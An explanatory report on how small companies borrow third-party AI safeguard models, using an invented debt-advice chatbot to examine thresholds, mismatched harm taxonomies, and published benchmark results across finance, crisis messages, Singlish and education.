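# How small companies depend on third-party safeguard models, and who is responsible when one fails

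## What is a safeguard model, and why do small companies borrow one?

A safeguard model is an AI model that checks whether a message, or an answer from another AI model, breaks a set of rules. Engineers also call it a guard model, a guardrail or a moderation classifier. It takes in text (some versions also take images) and returns a verdict, a score or a list of the kinds of harm it detected, and other software acts on the result. Companies use safeguard models to screen the messages going to and from their chatbots, and online communities use them to screen what members post.

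Automated screening is older than chatbots. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, trace it from spam filters and keyword blacklists to the classifiers that Facebook described in 2017, and then to 2020, when the pandemic left platforms without much of their human moderation staff and they relied on software instead. According to *Opir* (2026), a paper on a newer classifier, safeguard models built from large language models began with Llama Guard in 2023. To build it, researchers at Meta took a language model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and trained it further on examples sorted into six categories of harm.

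Small companies rarely build a safeguard model and usually borrow one instead. The example throughout is an invented company with ten staff that runs a debt-advice chatbot. It rents the chat model, which is the model that talks to users, from a large AI firm. Users send the chatbot 100,000 messages a month. About 200 of these need action, for example because the user hints at suicide or reports threats from an illegal lender. The rest are about payment dates, interest and letters from creditors.

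### The path of one message

Suppose a user writes that they have missed three payments and can see no way out. The company's software first sends this message to the safeguard model for the input check, before the chat model receives it. The safeguard model returns a score for each kind of harm, perhaps 0.35 for self-harm on a scale from 0 to 1. The company has chosen a threshold of 0.5 and treats any message scoring at or above it as harmful, so this one passes and the chat model writes a reply. The software then sends the reply to the safeguard model for the output check. If the reply passes, the user sees it. If either check raises a flag, the software can block the exchange and show a stock response, or queue the conversation for a member of staff.

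A company can run either check alone. NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, a listing that reproduces Meta's notes on its Llama Guard 4 model, describes the tradeoff. An input check catches harmful content before the chat model responds. An output check lets the chat model try to answer a bad request safely, and blocks the answer only if it is unsafe. In some of Meta's internal tests, input checks reduced safety violations more than output checks did, but they also made the whole system refuse more often. Those refusals matter a good deal for the debt-advice company, because a person in distress who is refused may not write again.

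Many chatbots display an answer word by word as the chat model produces it, but OpenAI warns in its moderation guide that scores for such an answer arrive only once the full text exists. By then, a company that streams answers has already shown the user whatever the check was meant to stop. The check can also fail and return an error, so the company has to decide beforehand whether to let unchecked messages through. OpenAI also cautions that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content, as a reply that points a user to a suicide helpline might. It advises companies to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic decisions to block.

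### Three forms of borrowing

The simplest form is a hosted service, where the company sends text over the internet to a supplier's computers and gets scores back. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free, accepts text and images, and scores them in 13 categories such as harassment, self-harm and violence. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025) group it with Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails. They call all three black boxes because the customer sees a risk score or its consequence, but not how the supplier arrived at it. Suppliers also use different scales. OpenAI's service gives continuous scores from 0 to 1, Azure gives whole numbers from 0 to 7, and Google's Model Armor gives whole numbers from 0 to 3. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safeguard models in South-East Asian languages, had to convert the Azure and Google scores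 to a scale from 0 to 1. A company that changes supplier therefore cannot keep its old score threshold.

*AprielGuard* (2025), which presents a competing model, acknowledges that OpenAI's and Azure's services and the Perspective API (which Google is shutting down) are easy to integrate, but argues that such tools often fall short at checking the inputs and outputs of generative AI.

A company can instead download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters under a licence. Most of these models come with a fixed harm taxonomy, a list of harm categories and definitions learned in training. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and 14 categories, and it outputs either "safe" or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories. Qwen3Guard, made by the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, comes in three sizes, the smallest with 0.6 billion parameters.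 It sorts content into safe, unsafe and "controversial", an intermediate level for content whose harmfulness depends on the setting. The company using Qwen3Guard decides how to handle controversial content.

The newest form is the policy-reading model, which takes the company's own written rules at the moment of use. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with an ordinary classifier, which is trained on thousands of examples that people labelled under some policy. The classifier isn't given the policy itself, so it infers the boundary from what the harmful examples have in common, and the developer has to retrain it to move that boundary. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the company submits a policy along with the content to classify, and gets back a conclusion with the reasoning that led to it. The company can change the rules by editing the policy. The model is slower and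 needs more computing power than an ordinary classifier, and OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

A company can't always set a threshold. Mozilla.ai's documentation for *gpt-oss-safeguard*, written for a software library that runs many safeguard models, says that the model returns a verdict without a score. The library also returns *Llama Guard* results without a score. A company using either model through this library can still change the policy text or switch categories off.

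### Who controls what

Up to four parties stand behind each check. The developer trains and releases the safeguard model. The host runs it on its own computers and sells or gives access. The deployer puts it to work in a service, as the debt-advice company does. The user writes the message. (OpenAI's documents use "developer" for the company that builds an application, which is the deployer here.)

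One firm may fill two of these roles. OpenAI, for example, both developed and hosts its moderation endpoint. With open-weight models, the developer and host are often different firms. Meta developed Llama Guard 4, but NVIDIA and DeepInfra each host it, and Microsoft offers OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* on its cloud. A deployer that runs a downloaded model on its own machines is its own host.

The developer controls the training data, the taxonomy and the licence. The host controls the price, the hours of service and which version of the model answers a request. The deployer controls none of these, but it chooses the safeguard model, where in the pipeline the checks run, the threshold if there is one, and what happens after a flag. The user controls only the wording of the message and usually does not know a safeguard model exists.

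Suppliers expect the company deploying a safeguard model to do a fair amount of work itself. NVIDIA tells users of Llama Guard 4 to work with their "internal model team" to make sure the model suits their industry. A ten-person debt-advice company has no such team, which is a large part of why it borrowed a model.

### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

A safeguard model can miss harmful content, or it can raise a false alarm by flagging harmless content. Recall is the share of harmful items that the model flags, so a model that flags 160 of the debt-advice company's 200 serious messages has a recall of 80% and 40 misses. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the model flags. Even a 1% rate would produce 998 false alarms a month from the company's 99,800 harmless messages.

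Lowering the threshold makes the model flag more messages, both harmful and harmless, so it misses fewer harmful ones but wrongly flags more harmless ones. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is typical. The last column is based on two minutes of staff time per flagged message.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Serious messages caught | Misses | False alarms | Hours of review a month |
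|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90% | 4% | 180 | 20 | 3,992 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 1% | 160 | 40 | 998 | 39 |
| 0.8 | 60% | 0.2% | 120 | 80 | 200 | 11 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 catches 20 more people in trouble each month, but it also adds 2,994 false alarms, about 150 for every extra catch. Reviewing them takes most of one employee's working month. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (2026), a comparison of 14 models, treats recall as the critical measure because a miss is more dangerous than a false alarm. That is surely right for a single message, but over a month in a company of ten, false alarms matter too, because a reviewer with a hundred of them in the queue reaches the one real case late or skims past it. According to Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, operators of production systems usually fix the false-positive rate they can tolerate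 and then measure how much recall remains.

Published figures can be much worse than those in the table. On Meta's own test set, Llama Guard 4 had a recall of 69% and a false-positive rate of 11% when it checked answers in English. If those rates held for the debt-advice company's traffic, the model would catch 138 serious messages, miss 62 and raise almost 11,000 false alarms, so about one flag in 80 would be real. The rates probably would not hold, because a question about a payment date is easier to recognise as harmless than the average item in a safety test, and Meta averaged its result over 13 kinds of harm, most of which a debt adviser rarely sees. The company cannot learn its own rates from Meta's figures, so it has to measure them on its own messages.

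### Why not build one?

The main obstacle to training a safeguard model is getting enough labelled examples. Qwen's team trained Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses. OpenAI describes using thousands of hand-picked examples for an ordinary classifier. The debt-advice company couldn't collect even that many, because its serious cases are so rare. To find 1,000 of them, staff would have to read 500,000 of the company's own messages, or five months' worth. At ten seconds a message, this would take nearly 1,400 hours, and the training set would still be small and labelled by ten people with no background in the work.

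Expertise is scarce too. Givens, Ruane and Bhatia, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights organisation, wrote in 2025 that safety tools are often costly and slow to build and need technical skill that small platforms in particular lack. The Tech Coalition's *How to build child safety capability without starting from scratch* reports that many technology companies have no dedicated child-safety specialist. Small companies could buy the whole service from a commercial vendor, but according to ROOST's *Coop 1.0*, enterprise vendors price smaller platforms out. All three organisations promote shared tools and so have a reason to stress the shortage, but the arithmetic of rare cases independently supports the same conclusion.

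Computing matters less than one might expect. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model needs a data-centre processor (OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* listing specifies a single NVIDIA H100), but small models need far less. Na trained a classifier of 395 million parameters that matched a much larger reasoning model on public tests with about a hundredth of the computation, though this too relied on 127,465 labelled examples that other researchers had already published. Renting is cheaper still. DeepInfra's *Llama-Guard-4-12B* listing gives a price of $0.18 per million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). If the debt-advice company checked every message and every reply, at 500 tokens per check, it would use 100 million tokens a month and pay $18. OpenAI's endpoint would be free. The price of the model is tiny compared with that of 39 hours of staff time for reviewing flags, and a free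 service that a programmer can connect in an afternoon is very hard for a small company to turn down.

Licences narrow the choice somewhat. *AprielGuard* points out that several open models have licences that restrict commercial use. Both gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter classifier from the French company Mistral, are available under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that lets anyone use and modify them. Ponak introduced Shieldstral in 2026 in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*.

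### How common is the practice?

Nobody appears to have counted the small companies that depend on a borrowed safeguard model, but researchers write as if the practice were widespread. Na calls guardrails "standard infrastructure", and Kuamr and colleagues, who work for a company that sells guardrails, say that classifier services such as OpenAI's and Azure's are the most common kind in commercial use, but neither paper gives figures.

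Download counts are the closest available measure of how many companies use safeguard models. On Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, the smallest Qwen3Guard model had 1,334,225 downloads in a single month, according to the site's June 2026 count. The large gpt-oss-safeguard model had 5,595 in the site's August count. Much of the gap is probably due to size, since the Qwen model runs on ordinary hardware. Neither figure can be converted into a number of companies, because an automated system may download the same model every time it restarts, and researchers and hobbyists download models too. The counts also exclude hosted services, which are probably the most common way the smallest firms use these models.

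*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) studies dependence through the business relationships between organisations. The researchers searched the web month by month for news articles, press releases and company blogs published since November 2022, and had a language model extract every business relationship from more than 13,000 documents. After filtering, the map held 4,520 organisations. Among 3,677 companies, the best-connected tenth held about 80% of the relationships. The researchers checked 50 entries by hand against the sources and confirmed 45 in full, but could no longer check most of the rest.

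This is good evidence that the AI industry as a whole depends on a few suppliers, but much weaker evidence about safeguard models. The researchers began their search from 36 large model providers and warn that coverage is densest around them. Their breakdown of concentration covers computing, data and models, but not safety tools. The method also relies on somebody having announced the relationship. A ten-person company doesn't announce that it has signed up for a free moderation endpoint, so the map would leave out the kind of dependence this report examines.

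ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a further, indirect sign of demand. The non-profit launched in February 2025 with more than $27 million from Google, OpenAI, Roblox, Discord and others, according to Bloomberg's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025). It distributes free safety software to organisations of any size, and its Model Community gathers open safeguard models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, with advice on using them. ROOST reports that one adopter of Coop, its free tool for human review, expects to cut its yearly safety-tool spending by about 95%, but that adopter serves tens of millions of users. Kyodo, a messaging platform with a small team, is a closer match to the debt-advice company. It credits Coop with catching threats that the platform had previously missed. Both cases concern software that brings flagged content to a human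 reviewer, and ROOST gives no figure for how many small platforms run the safeguard models that flag the content.

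## Why do a supplier's harm categories miss a specialist company's cases?

A safeguard model recognises the harms its developer trained it to recognise, and most developers have general-purpose chatbots and social media in mind. The debt-advice company works in a narrower field. Its chatbot might receive three messages like these. One user asks how to alter a payslip so that a lender will approve a loan. Another has borrowed from a neighbour who now comes to the door every Friday wanting more. A third writes that his family would manage better without him. The company wants a member of staff to see all three, but only the payslip question clearly fits a typical supplier's categories.

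This is a taxonomy mismatch, meaning that the harms in the supplier's taxonomy differ from those the deployer needs to catch. It is a separate problem from ordinary inaccuracy, because a better model trained on the same categories would still pass the other two messages, perhaps with more confidence.

### How categories fail to match

Sometimes the supplier's taxonomy has no category for the harm. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) defines 13 categories, which cover harassment, hate, illicit advice, self-harm, sexual content and violence. A message about a borrower's debt to a loan shark fits none of them unless it also describes violence.

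A category's name can also suggest cases that its definition leaves out. *FinGuard* (Dou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a taxonomy for a financial safeguard model, derived from Chinese financial regulations, that includes "Illegal Lending". A debt adviser would take this to mean lending by an unlicensed lender, but the taxonomy uses it for a lender granting excessive or unauthorised credit. Someone comparing products by their lists of categories would reasonably assume that loan sharks were covered.

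Categories for financial advice also differ between models. Llama Guard 4 has a category that covers any specialised financial, medical or legal advice, according to NVIDIA's listing. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), Alibaba-AAIG's paper on another open model, describes a narrower finance category, for advice that is unlicensed, speculative or high-risk and could lose somebody a significant amount of money. A careful answer about combining two loans would fall under Llama Guard 4's category but not YuFeng-XGuard's.

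Two suppliers may agree on what a category means and still differ in how strictly they apply it. If a user writes "I could strangle that bailiff", a strict supplier might label it a threat, while a more lenient one might treat it as venting. The YuFeng-XGuard team encountered such differences when it relabelled training data from many sources under a single standard. Some items changed from safe to unsafe, or the reverse, and the team discarded conflicting items amounting to about 10% of the data.

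Mismatches can also come from the audience or the language. An explanation of how to open a betting account is acceptable on a service for adults but inappropriate in a homework app. A model trained mostly on standard English may fail to recognise abuse in a local dialect, even when its taxonomy has the right category.

### The company's cases against two taxonomies

The table sets the debt-advice company's needs against the written definitions of OpenAI's 13 categories and Llama Guard 4's 14.

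| What the company needs to catch | OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks how to fake a payslip for a loan | Illicit | Non-Violent Crimes, which includes fraud |
| A user has paid a fee for a loan that never arrived | No category | No category for victims of fraud |
| A user reports threats from an illegal lender | No category for the report, though quoted threats may trigger one | No category for the report |
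| The chatbot suggests an unlicensed lender | Illicit, if the answer explains how to commit an illicit act | Possibly Non-Violent Crimes; Specialized Advice |
| The chatbot gives wrong advice about a court claim | No category | Specialized Advice, which also covers correct advice |
| A user states an intention to commit suicide | Self-harm/intent | No clear category |
| A user hints at suicide | Doubtful: self-harm/intent requires the speaker to express it | No clear category |

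A trained model learns from examples, so it can flag more or less than its written definitions cover. Llama Guard 4, for example, may well flag a plain statement of suicidal intent, although its definition covers only content that enables, encourages or endorses self-harm. The company should therefore use such a table to decide what to test.

Most of the gaps arise because these taxonomies list things that a person or an AI model ought not to write, whereas the company is often looking for a person who needs help. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* repeatedly begins its descriptions of the Llama Guard categories with what AI models "should not create". A woman who reports a loan shark may need help, but she has written nothing objectionable. OpenAI's category for self-harm intent is the main exception in the table, since it describes the speaker's situation.

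Llama Guard 4's advice category creates the opposite problem. The chatbot's whole job is to give specialised financial advice, so an output check could flag its best answers. If the company switches the category off, it loses the only one that might catch bad advice about a court claim.

Choosing a different model would close some of the gaps. *YuFeng-XGuard* has categories for finance, economic crimes, threats and unqualified legal advice, but these too describe harmful content, and a victim's report has no obvious place among them. Deployers can also change the categories. Meta invites them to edit the category descriptions given to Llama Guard, and YuFeng-XGuard and the newer model in *SingGuard* (2026) let them add or narrow rules when the model is used. These options do not show how reliably a model applies rules it did not learn in training.

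### Disagreement about strictness

Most published comparisons of safeguard models use a score called F1. It combines recall with precision, which is the share of flagged items that really are harmful:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1, but researchers often multiply it by 100, and the figures below are given that way. It depends heavily on how much of the test material is harmful. A model with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% has an F1 of 88 on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages. On the debt-advice company's traffic, where 200 messages in 100,000 are serious, the same model has an F1 of 24. F1 is useful for comparing models on one test, but a company can't assume a model will have the same F1 on its own service.

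When the Qwen team compared safeguard models on several public tests, it found that the tests disagreed about what counts as unsafe (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). WildGuard, an older model, matched the labels in NVIDIA's Aegis dataset but flagged far too much by the standards of OpenAI's public moderation test. The tests disagreed more about users' messages than about AI answers. The team suspects that some test-makers label a borderline question safe because they assume the chat model will answer it safely, while others prefer to flag it.

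Their response was the "controversial" label. The team had noticed that doubling the share of safe examples in the training data made a model more permissive, so it used the mix of examples to find the borderline. The researchers split their data in half and trained two models on each half, one inclined to flag more and the other less. They then ran each pair on the half it had not seen. Where the two models disagreed, the researchers labelled the item controversial. (Their observation has an uncomfortable side for customers: a model's strictness can come from the proportions of its training data, which no written policy reveals.)

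A deployer can then treat controversial items as unsafe, which the team calls strict mode, or as safe, which it calls loose mode. For the version with 8 billion parameters, the choice changed the F1 scores on users' messages a great deal:

| Test | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| OpenAI's moderation test | 68.8 | 81.3 |

The two columns show the same model and differ only in how they treat the middle group. A reader who saw only one cell of the table might call the model excellent or mediocre, depending on which cell it was.

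The Qwen team reports a headline average of 90.0 across seven English tests of users' messages, but it picked the better mode for each test after seeing the results. Using either mode throughout gives an average of about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of a rival model in the same comparison. A company has to choose its mode before it knows which kind of test its traffic resembles.

Wang and Li (2025), who built a competing product with an adjustable threshold, object in *OpenGuardrails* that the two modes are all-or-nothing. They point out that a financial institution may care most about fraudulent advice and leaked data, while a creative-writing platform may want to switch off political filtering. Their criticism is only partly right. Qwen3Guard returns a category along with its label, so a programmer could treat controversial messages about self-harm as unsafe and controversial insults as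 safe. But the company can't adjust the threshold in small steps, because the model's ordinary output is a label without a score. The debt-advice company may do best to send the controversial self-harm messages to a person.

Labellers disagree even when they share definitions. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) pooled 32,460 items from nine public datasets and had three AI models from different companies relabel them under 15 shared categories. All three models agreed on both safety and category for 20,133 items, or 62%. Human annotators settled the rest.

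The researchers then tested existing safeguard models on part of this collection. The largest Qwen3Guard model separated safe from unsafe items with 76% accuracy, but its average F1 score for naming the right category was only 27. Training it on examples labelled under the new scheme raised that F1 score to 71. Some of the original gap arose because the model had learned nine categories and had to match them to the test's 15. The deployer faces the same problem if its software sends self-harm flags to one colleague and fraud flags to another.

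The improvement did not carry over well to new datasets. When Mo and colleagues tested the retrained model on items from two datasets they had held back, its F1 for detecting unsafe content was 37, compared with 91 on material from familiar sources. The held-back material may contain fewer unsafe items, which would by itself lower F1. Still, the size of the drop suggests that the model had learned patterns specific to particular datasets along with the definitions.

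### Financial rule-breaking

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of safeguard models in specialist fields. It covers 19 models and eight domains, including finance, law and education. The researchers collected more than 150 policy documents, such as platform rules and regulators' reports, and used language models to extract over 1,000 specific rules. They then had models with weak or no safety training write messages that broke each rule. They used a further prompt to create a harmless version of each message with as few changes as possible, so a request for help with a fraud might become a request for help spotting one. The collection has more than 100,000 items, about half of them harmful.

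These are some of the results. GDPR is the European Union's data-protection law, and "private messages" means the messaging part of the social-media domain.

| Model | Finance: recall | Finance: F1 | GDPR: recall | Education: recall | Private messages: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 86.0% | 90.4 | 87.8% | 84.4% | 81.6% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 82.8% | 64.6 | 60.2% | 31.4% | 36.3% |
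| Llama Guard 4 | 60.6% | 58.5 | 3.4% | 23.1% | 54.8% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 9.1% | 16.6 | 10.5% | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| Azure Content Safety | 0% | 0 | 0.3% | 1.8% | 12.7% |

Azure caught nothing in finance because its standard text categories are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and a polite request for help with money laundering involves none of these. OpenAI's model has a category for illicit advice, which probably explains why it caught 9.1%. The company's older text-only model, which lacked that category, also caught nothing in finance. The results are useful to a buyer because they show which harmful messages would get through, though it is unfair to the services' engineers to mark the services down for harms they never claimed to cover.

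Scope can explain at most part of the gap, however. Hate and harassment are central to what OpenAI's and Microsoft's services are meant to detect, yet both services also did badly on private messages, where such content is common. The test itself must also lower their scores. Its messages were written by language models and may be unlike anything in the services' training data, and the harmless twins were designed to be hard to classify. The gap between 86% and 9% therefore reflects differences both in categories and in how well each model handles this style of writing.

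Recall alone also makes some models look better than they are. Llama Guard 2's recall on finance is close to Granite Guardian's. But with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, its F1 score of 64.6 implies that it also flagged roughly three-quarters of the harmless finance messages. The same calculation gives about 4% for Granite Guardian.

Llama Guard 4 has a privacy category, but the definition covers responses that *contain* sensitive personal information. A request for help collecting customers' data without their consent may break the law without containing any personal information. Recall in the GDPR column fell from 60.2% in Llama Guard 2 to 24.5% in the larger text version of Llama Guard 3, and then to 3.4%.

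Llama Guard 2 is two generations old, and Meta presents Llama Guard 4 as a drop-in replacement for the larger versions of Llama Guard 3. A company that followed that advice could lose coverage it relied on, though it would also gain some. On rules taken from Instagram, Kang and colleagues found that the series' average F1 score rose from 29 for the first version to 61 for the fourth. Misinformation detection improved greatly, but the hate speech score peaked with the third version and then slipped. OpenAI's poor results, by contrast, come from a model still in service. OpenAI's information sheet dated June 2026 describes the same September 2024 release.

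Two of the researchers work at Virtue AI, an AI security company, though its product is not among the 19. A more serious limit for the debt-advice company is that the test's finance rules hardly cover people in financial distress. They concern fraud, insider trading, disinformation and money laundering, and the researchers told the language model that extracted them to look for ways an adversary could misuse a chatbot.

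FinGuard comes closer to the company's field. To build their test, Dou and colleagues had a language model extract prohibited behaviour from 3,120 documents issued by Chinese financial regulators. Three senior experts reviewed the list, which has 35 subcategories, including loan fraud, misleading marketing, unlicensed financial activity and abusive debt collection. A language model wrote questions for each subcategory, and several other models answered them. Three experts then independently labelled question-and-answer pairs. They initially agreed on 86.9% of the pairs, discussed the rest, and kept 1,020.

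The last row below is simple arithmetic, based on the share of violations in the test. The other figures are the researchers' F1 scores.

| Model | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| FinGuard | 90.2 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.3 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 35.5 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose mode | 11.2 | 19.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 23.9 | 28.9 |
| Flagging everything | 84.3 | 47.2 |

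None of the four off-the-shelf safeguard models in the study had an F1 score above 53 on the questions. Because 73% of the questions break a rule, a program that flagged every question would score higher than GPT-5.1 and all the safeguard models except FinGuard. F1 is therefore a poor guide to which model is most capable here, but the low scores do show that the off-the-shelf models err mainly by missing forbidden questions. Qwen3Guard's score of 35.5 in strict mode means it caught only about a fifth to a quarter of them, and in loose mode it caught about 6%.

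Dou and colleagues attribute the gap to the mismatch between general safety categories and financial rules. Their test supports this explanation, but it also put the safeguard models at a disadvantage. FinGuard and the general-purpose models received the financial definitions with every question, while the safeguard models ran in their usual format with their usual categories, so they were not given the rules that applied. Still, the definitions alone were not enough. Qwen3-8B, the general model from which the researchers built FinGuard, also received them and scored only 16.7 on questions.

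FinGuard also had an advantage because its training questions came from the same process as the test questions. A smaller experiment gives an idea of how large that advantage was. Experts wrote 100 rule-breaking questions by hand, all about consumer rights, using ten policy documents from outside the researchers' collection. FinGuard's F1 was 68.4, which means it caught 52 of the 100, since the set had no harmless questions. After further training based on those documents, it caught 88, but the test couldn't measure how many false alarms came with the improvement.

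Buying a specialist model may not solve the problem. The figure of 52 means that FinGuard, which was built for finance and tested on finance, still missed nearly half the cases when the rules came from a new source. A debt adviser outside China would also be using it in a different language and under a different legal system. The financial training did not damage FinGuard's general performance. On general safety tests of users' messages, it averaged 81.0, slightly above the 79.2 of Qwen3-8B. But Qwen3Guard, which had trained on general safety data, averaged 86.8 in strict mode, so FinGuard would be a poor substitute for a general filter.

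Most of the researchers work for Alibaba and were testing their own model. Alibaba also makes Qwen3Guard, so they had no obvious reason to make that model look bad. Llama Guard 3, another safeguard model in their comparison, was already out of date when they published in May 2026.

### Messages from people in crisis

For the debt-advice company, the worst failure is missing a hint of suicide. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, compared a filter from the health-technology company Verily with OpenAI's omni-moderation and an NVIDIA safeguard model. They used language models to write 1,800 short messages with the abbreviations and spelling mistakes of real texting. Half were ordinary health questions, on topics such as appointments and bills. The other half expressed a crisis, with 100 messages each for abuse, neglect, eating disorders,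 psychosis, self-harm, suicide, substance misuse, violence towards others, and mixtures of these. Two clinicians labelled all the messages.

| Filter | Recall | False-positive rate | Crises missed, of 900 | False alarms, of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 99.0% | 0.8% | 9 | 7 |
| NVIDIA | 75.9% | 24.4% | 217 | 220 |
| OpenAI | 41.9% | 0.1% | 523 | 1 |

The list of crises explains much of OpenAI's alarming result. OpenAI has no category for neglect or psychosis, and its category for illicit advice does not cover a person describing abuse or a drug problem. Its recall ranged from 9.7% for one type of crisis to 91.6% for another. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the two rival products do not cover all of the same risks and say they expected uneven results.

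A second test in the same study helps separate the effect of a product's categories from how well it detects what they cover. The test used 794 messages from the suicide and self-harm part of NVIDIA's Aegis dataset, a subject all three products cover. OpenAI's recall more than doubled, to 88.2%. NVIDIA's reached 90.7%, although its model may have trained on some of these messages, and Verily's was 98.2%. Verily's false-positive rate rose to 14%, so it did not fully match its near-perfect record on its own messages. The two datasets also differ in style and length, which makes the comparison imperfect, but it suggests that much of OpenAI's failure on the first test came from crises outside its taxonomy.

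Neither test provides much evidence about how well safeguard models detect hints. Only 8.9% of the crisis messages in Verily's dataset, about 80 across all types of crisis, are ambiguous, and the rest state the danger outright. The message from the man who thinks his family would manage better without him belongs to that small group. Every message also stands alone, but a worried debtor may reveal the danger gradually over a conversation.

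Eight of the nine authors are Verily employees with shares in the company. Two of them, both clinicians, labelled the first dataset, and one of those two labelled the second with a clinician from outside Verily. The researchers tested Verily's filter on the same types of crisis it was designed to detect. The study still gives good evidence that a general filter can miss whole types of crisis, but weaker evidence that Verily's product would do as well on real messages from strangers as it did in the tests.

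Higher recall also brings more false alarms. The researchers calculate from the first test that, if crises made up 2% of messages, about 90% of OpenAI's flags would be real, against 72% of Verily's and 6% of NVIDIA's. A company with two people reading flags might notice the extra false alarms, although OpenAI's model would raise fewer of them partly because it misses more crises.

### Local languages, schools and children

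The best-documented example of a language mismatch comes from Singapore, where many people speak Singlish, an English mixed with Chinese, Malay and Tamil that has its own slang and terms of abuse. In 2024 GovTech Singapore, a government technology agency, built a classifier for Singlish. Foo and Khoo (2024) reported in *LionGuard* that the classifier beat widely used moderation services on Singlish by 14% at separating safe from unsafe text, and by up to 51% at identifying the kinds of harm.

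GovTech has since replaced that model. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *LionGuard 2*, tested the successor on RabakBench, a set of texts specific to Singapore, with these F1 scores among the results:

| Model | Singlish | Tamil |
|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | 66.6 |
| LionGuard 1.1 | 58.4 | 69.1 |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 64.0 | 7.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.6 | 73.0 |

The researchers also tested their own product here, but they handled categories better than most. They mapped every supplier's taxonomy onto six shared harms and did not count predictions that fell outside these, such as medical advice. A missing category is therefore unlikely to explain OpenAI's score of 7.4 in Tamil. OpenAI reports that its latest update improved accuracy across forty languages, but it gives no score for any of them, and a model can improve and still be very poor in a particular language.

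Llama Guard 4 did better than the local model in Tamil. The original LionGuard had earlier outperformed the commercial services, but on this newer test it scored below OpenAI's model in Singlish. A company can't assume that a model made for its region will beat a general one, or that a model that led on an earlier test still does.

Local data helped most. When Tan and colleagues trained their classifier only on comments from Singaporean forums, it reached an average F1 of 80.3. The same design reached 45.3 when trained only on public English datasets and 81.5 when trained on both. Machine-translating local comments into Malay and Tamil made results worse, perhaps because the translations lost the insult. The final training set had 26,207 texts, compared with the 1.19 million used to train Qwen3Guard. The team used language models to label the texts, after comparing several models with six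 human annotators.

This is somewhat encouraging for specialist companies. LionGuard 2 is small and retrains in under two minutes on an ordinary processor, but a government team had thousands of public comments to draw on, while the debt-advice company has 200 serious messages a month. The classifier also relies on a supplier, because it works on numerical representations of text from an OpenAI model. The researchers warn that an update to that model might force them to retrain.

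Researchers have paid much less attention to education. The clearest published test is Kang and colleagues' education material, which draws on rules about academic dishonesty, student privacy, biased content and unsafe online lessons. Recall varied as widely as it did in finance, from 84.4% for Granite Guardian to 3.7% for OpenAI and 1.8% for Azure. These examples are also synthetic, and missing cheating is hardly a failure for a service that never promised to detect it. Still, a company that supplies software to schools might expect such a service to catch more than it does.

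Products for children seem to lack even a test of this kind. The child-specific categories in OpenAI's and Llama Guard 4's lists concern sexual content and exploitation. *YuFeng-XGuard* also includes content that encourages minors to drink, smoke or skip school. But many answers are harmful only because a child is reading them, and a message rarely states the writer's age. The company behind a homework app knows who its users are, but the safeguard model receives only the text the app sends.

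## Can a company close the gap by writing its own policy?

A company using a policy-reading model sends its own rules with each message, so it no longer depends on the supplier's categories. The homework app's company can state in its policy that every user is a child, and the debt-advice company can define illegal lending as a debt adviser understands it. This gives a company more control than a product like Wang and Li's, which lets a customer choose categories and sensitivity for each request, but only from the supplier's list.

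### From policy to label

The company's software sends gpt-oss-safeguard the written policy together with the message to classify. The model first generates a chain of thought, which is reasoning about how the rules apply to the message. It then gives a label defined in the policy, such as 1 for a violation and 0 for none, and the company's software acts on that label. The company can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. OpenAI warns that the model works correctly only with the harmony prompt format.

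OpenAI first developed the method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI gave a model policies and content to label, and rewarded the model when its judgments matched those of human experts. The company wanted a model that could apply rules it had never seen.

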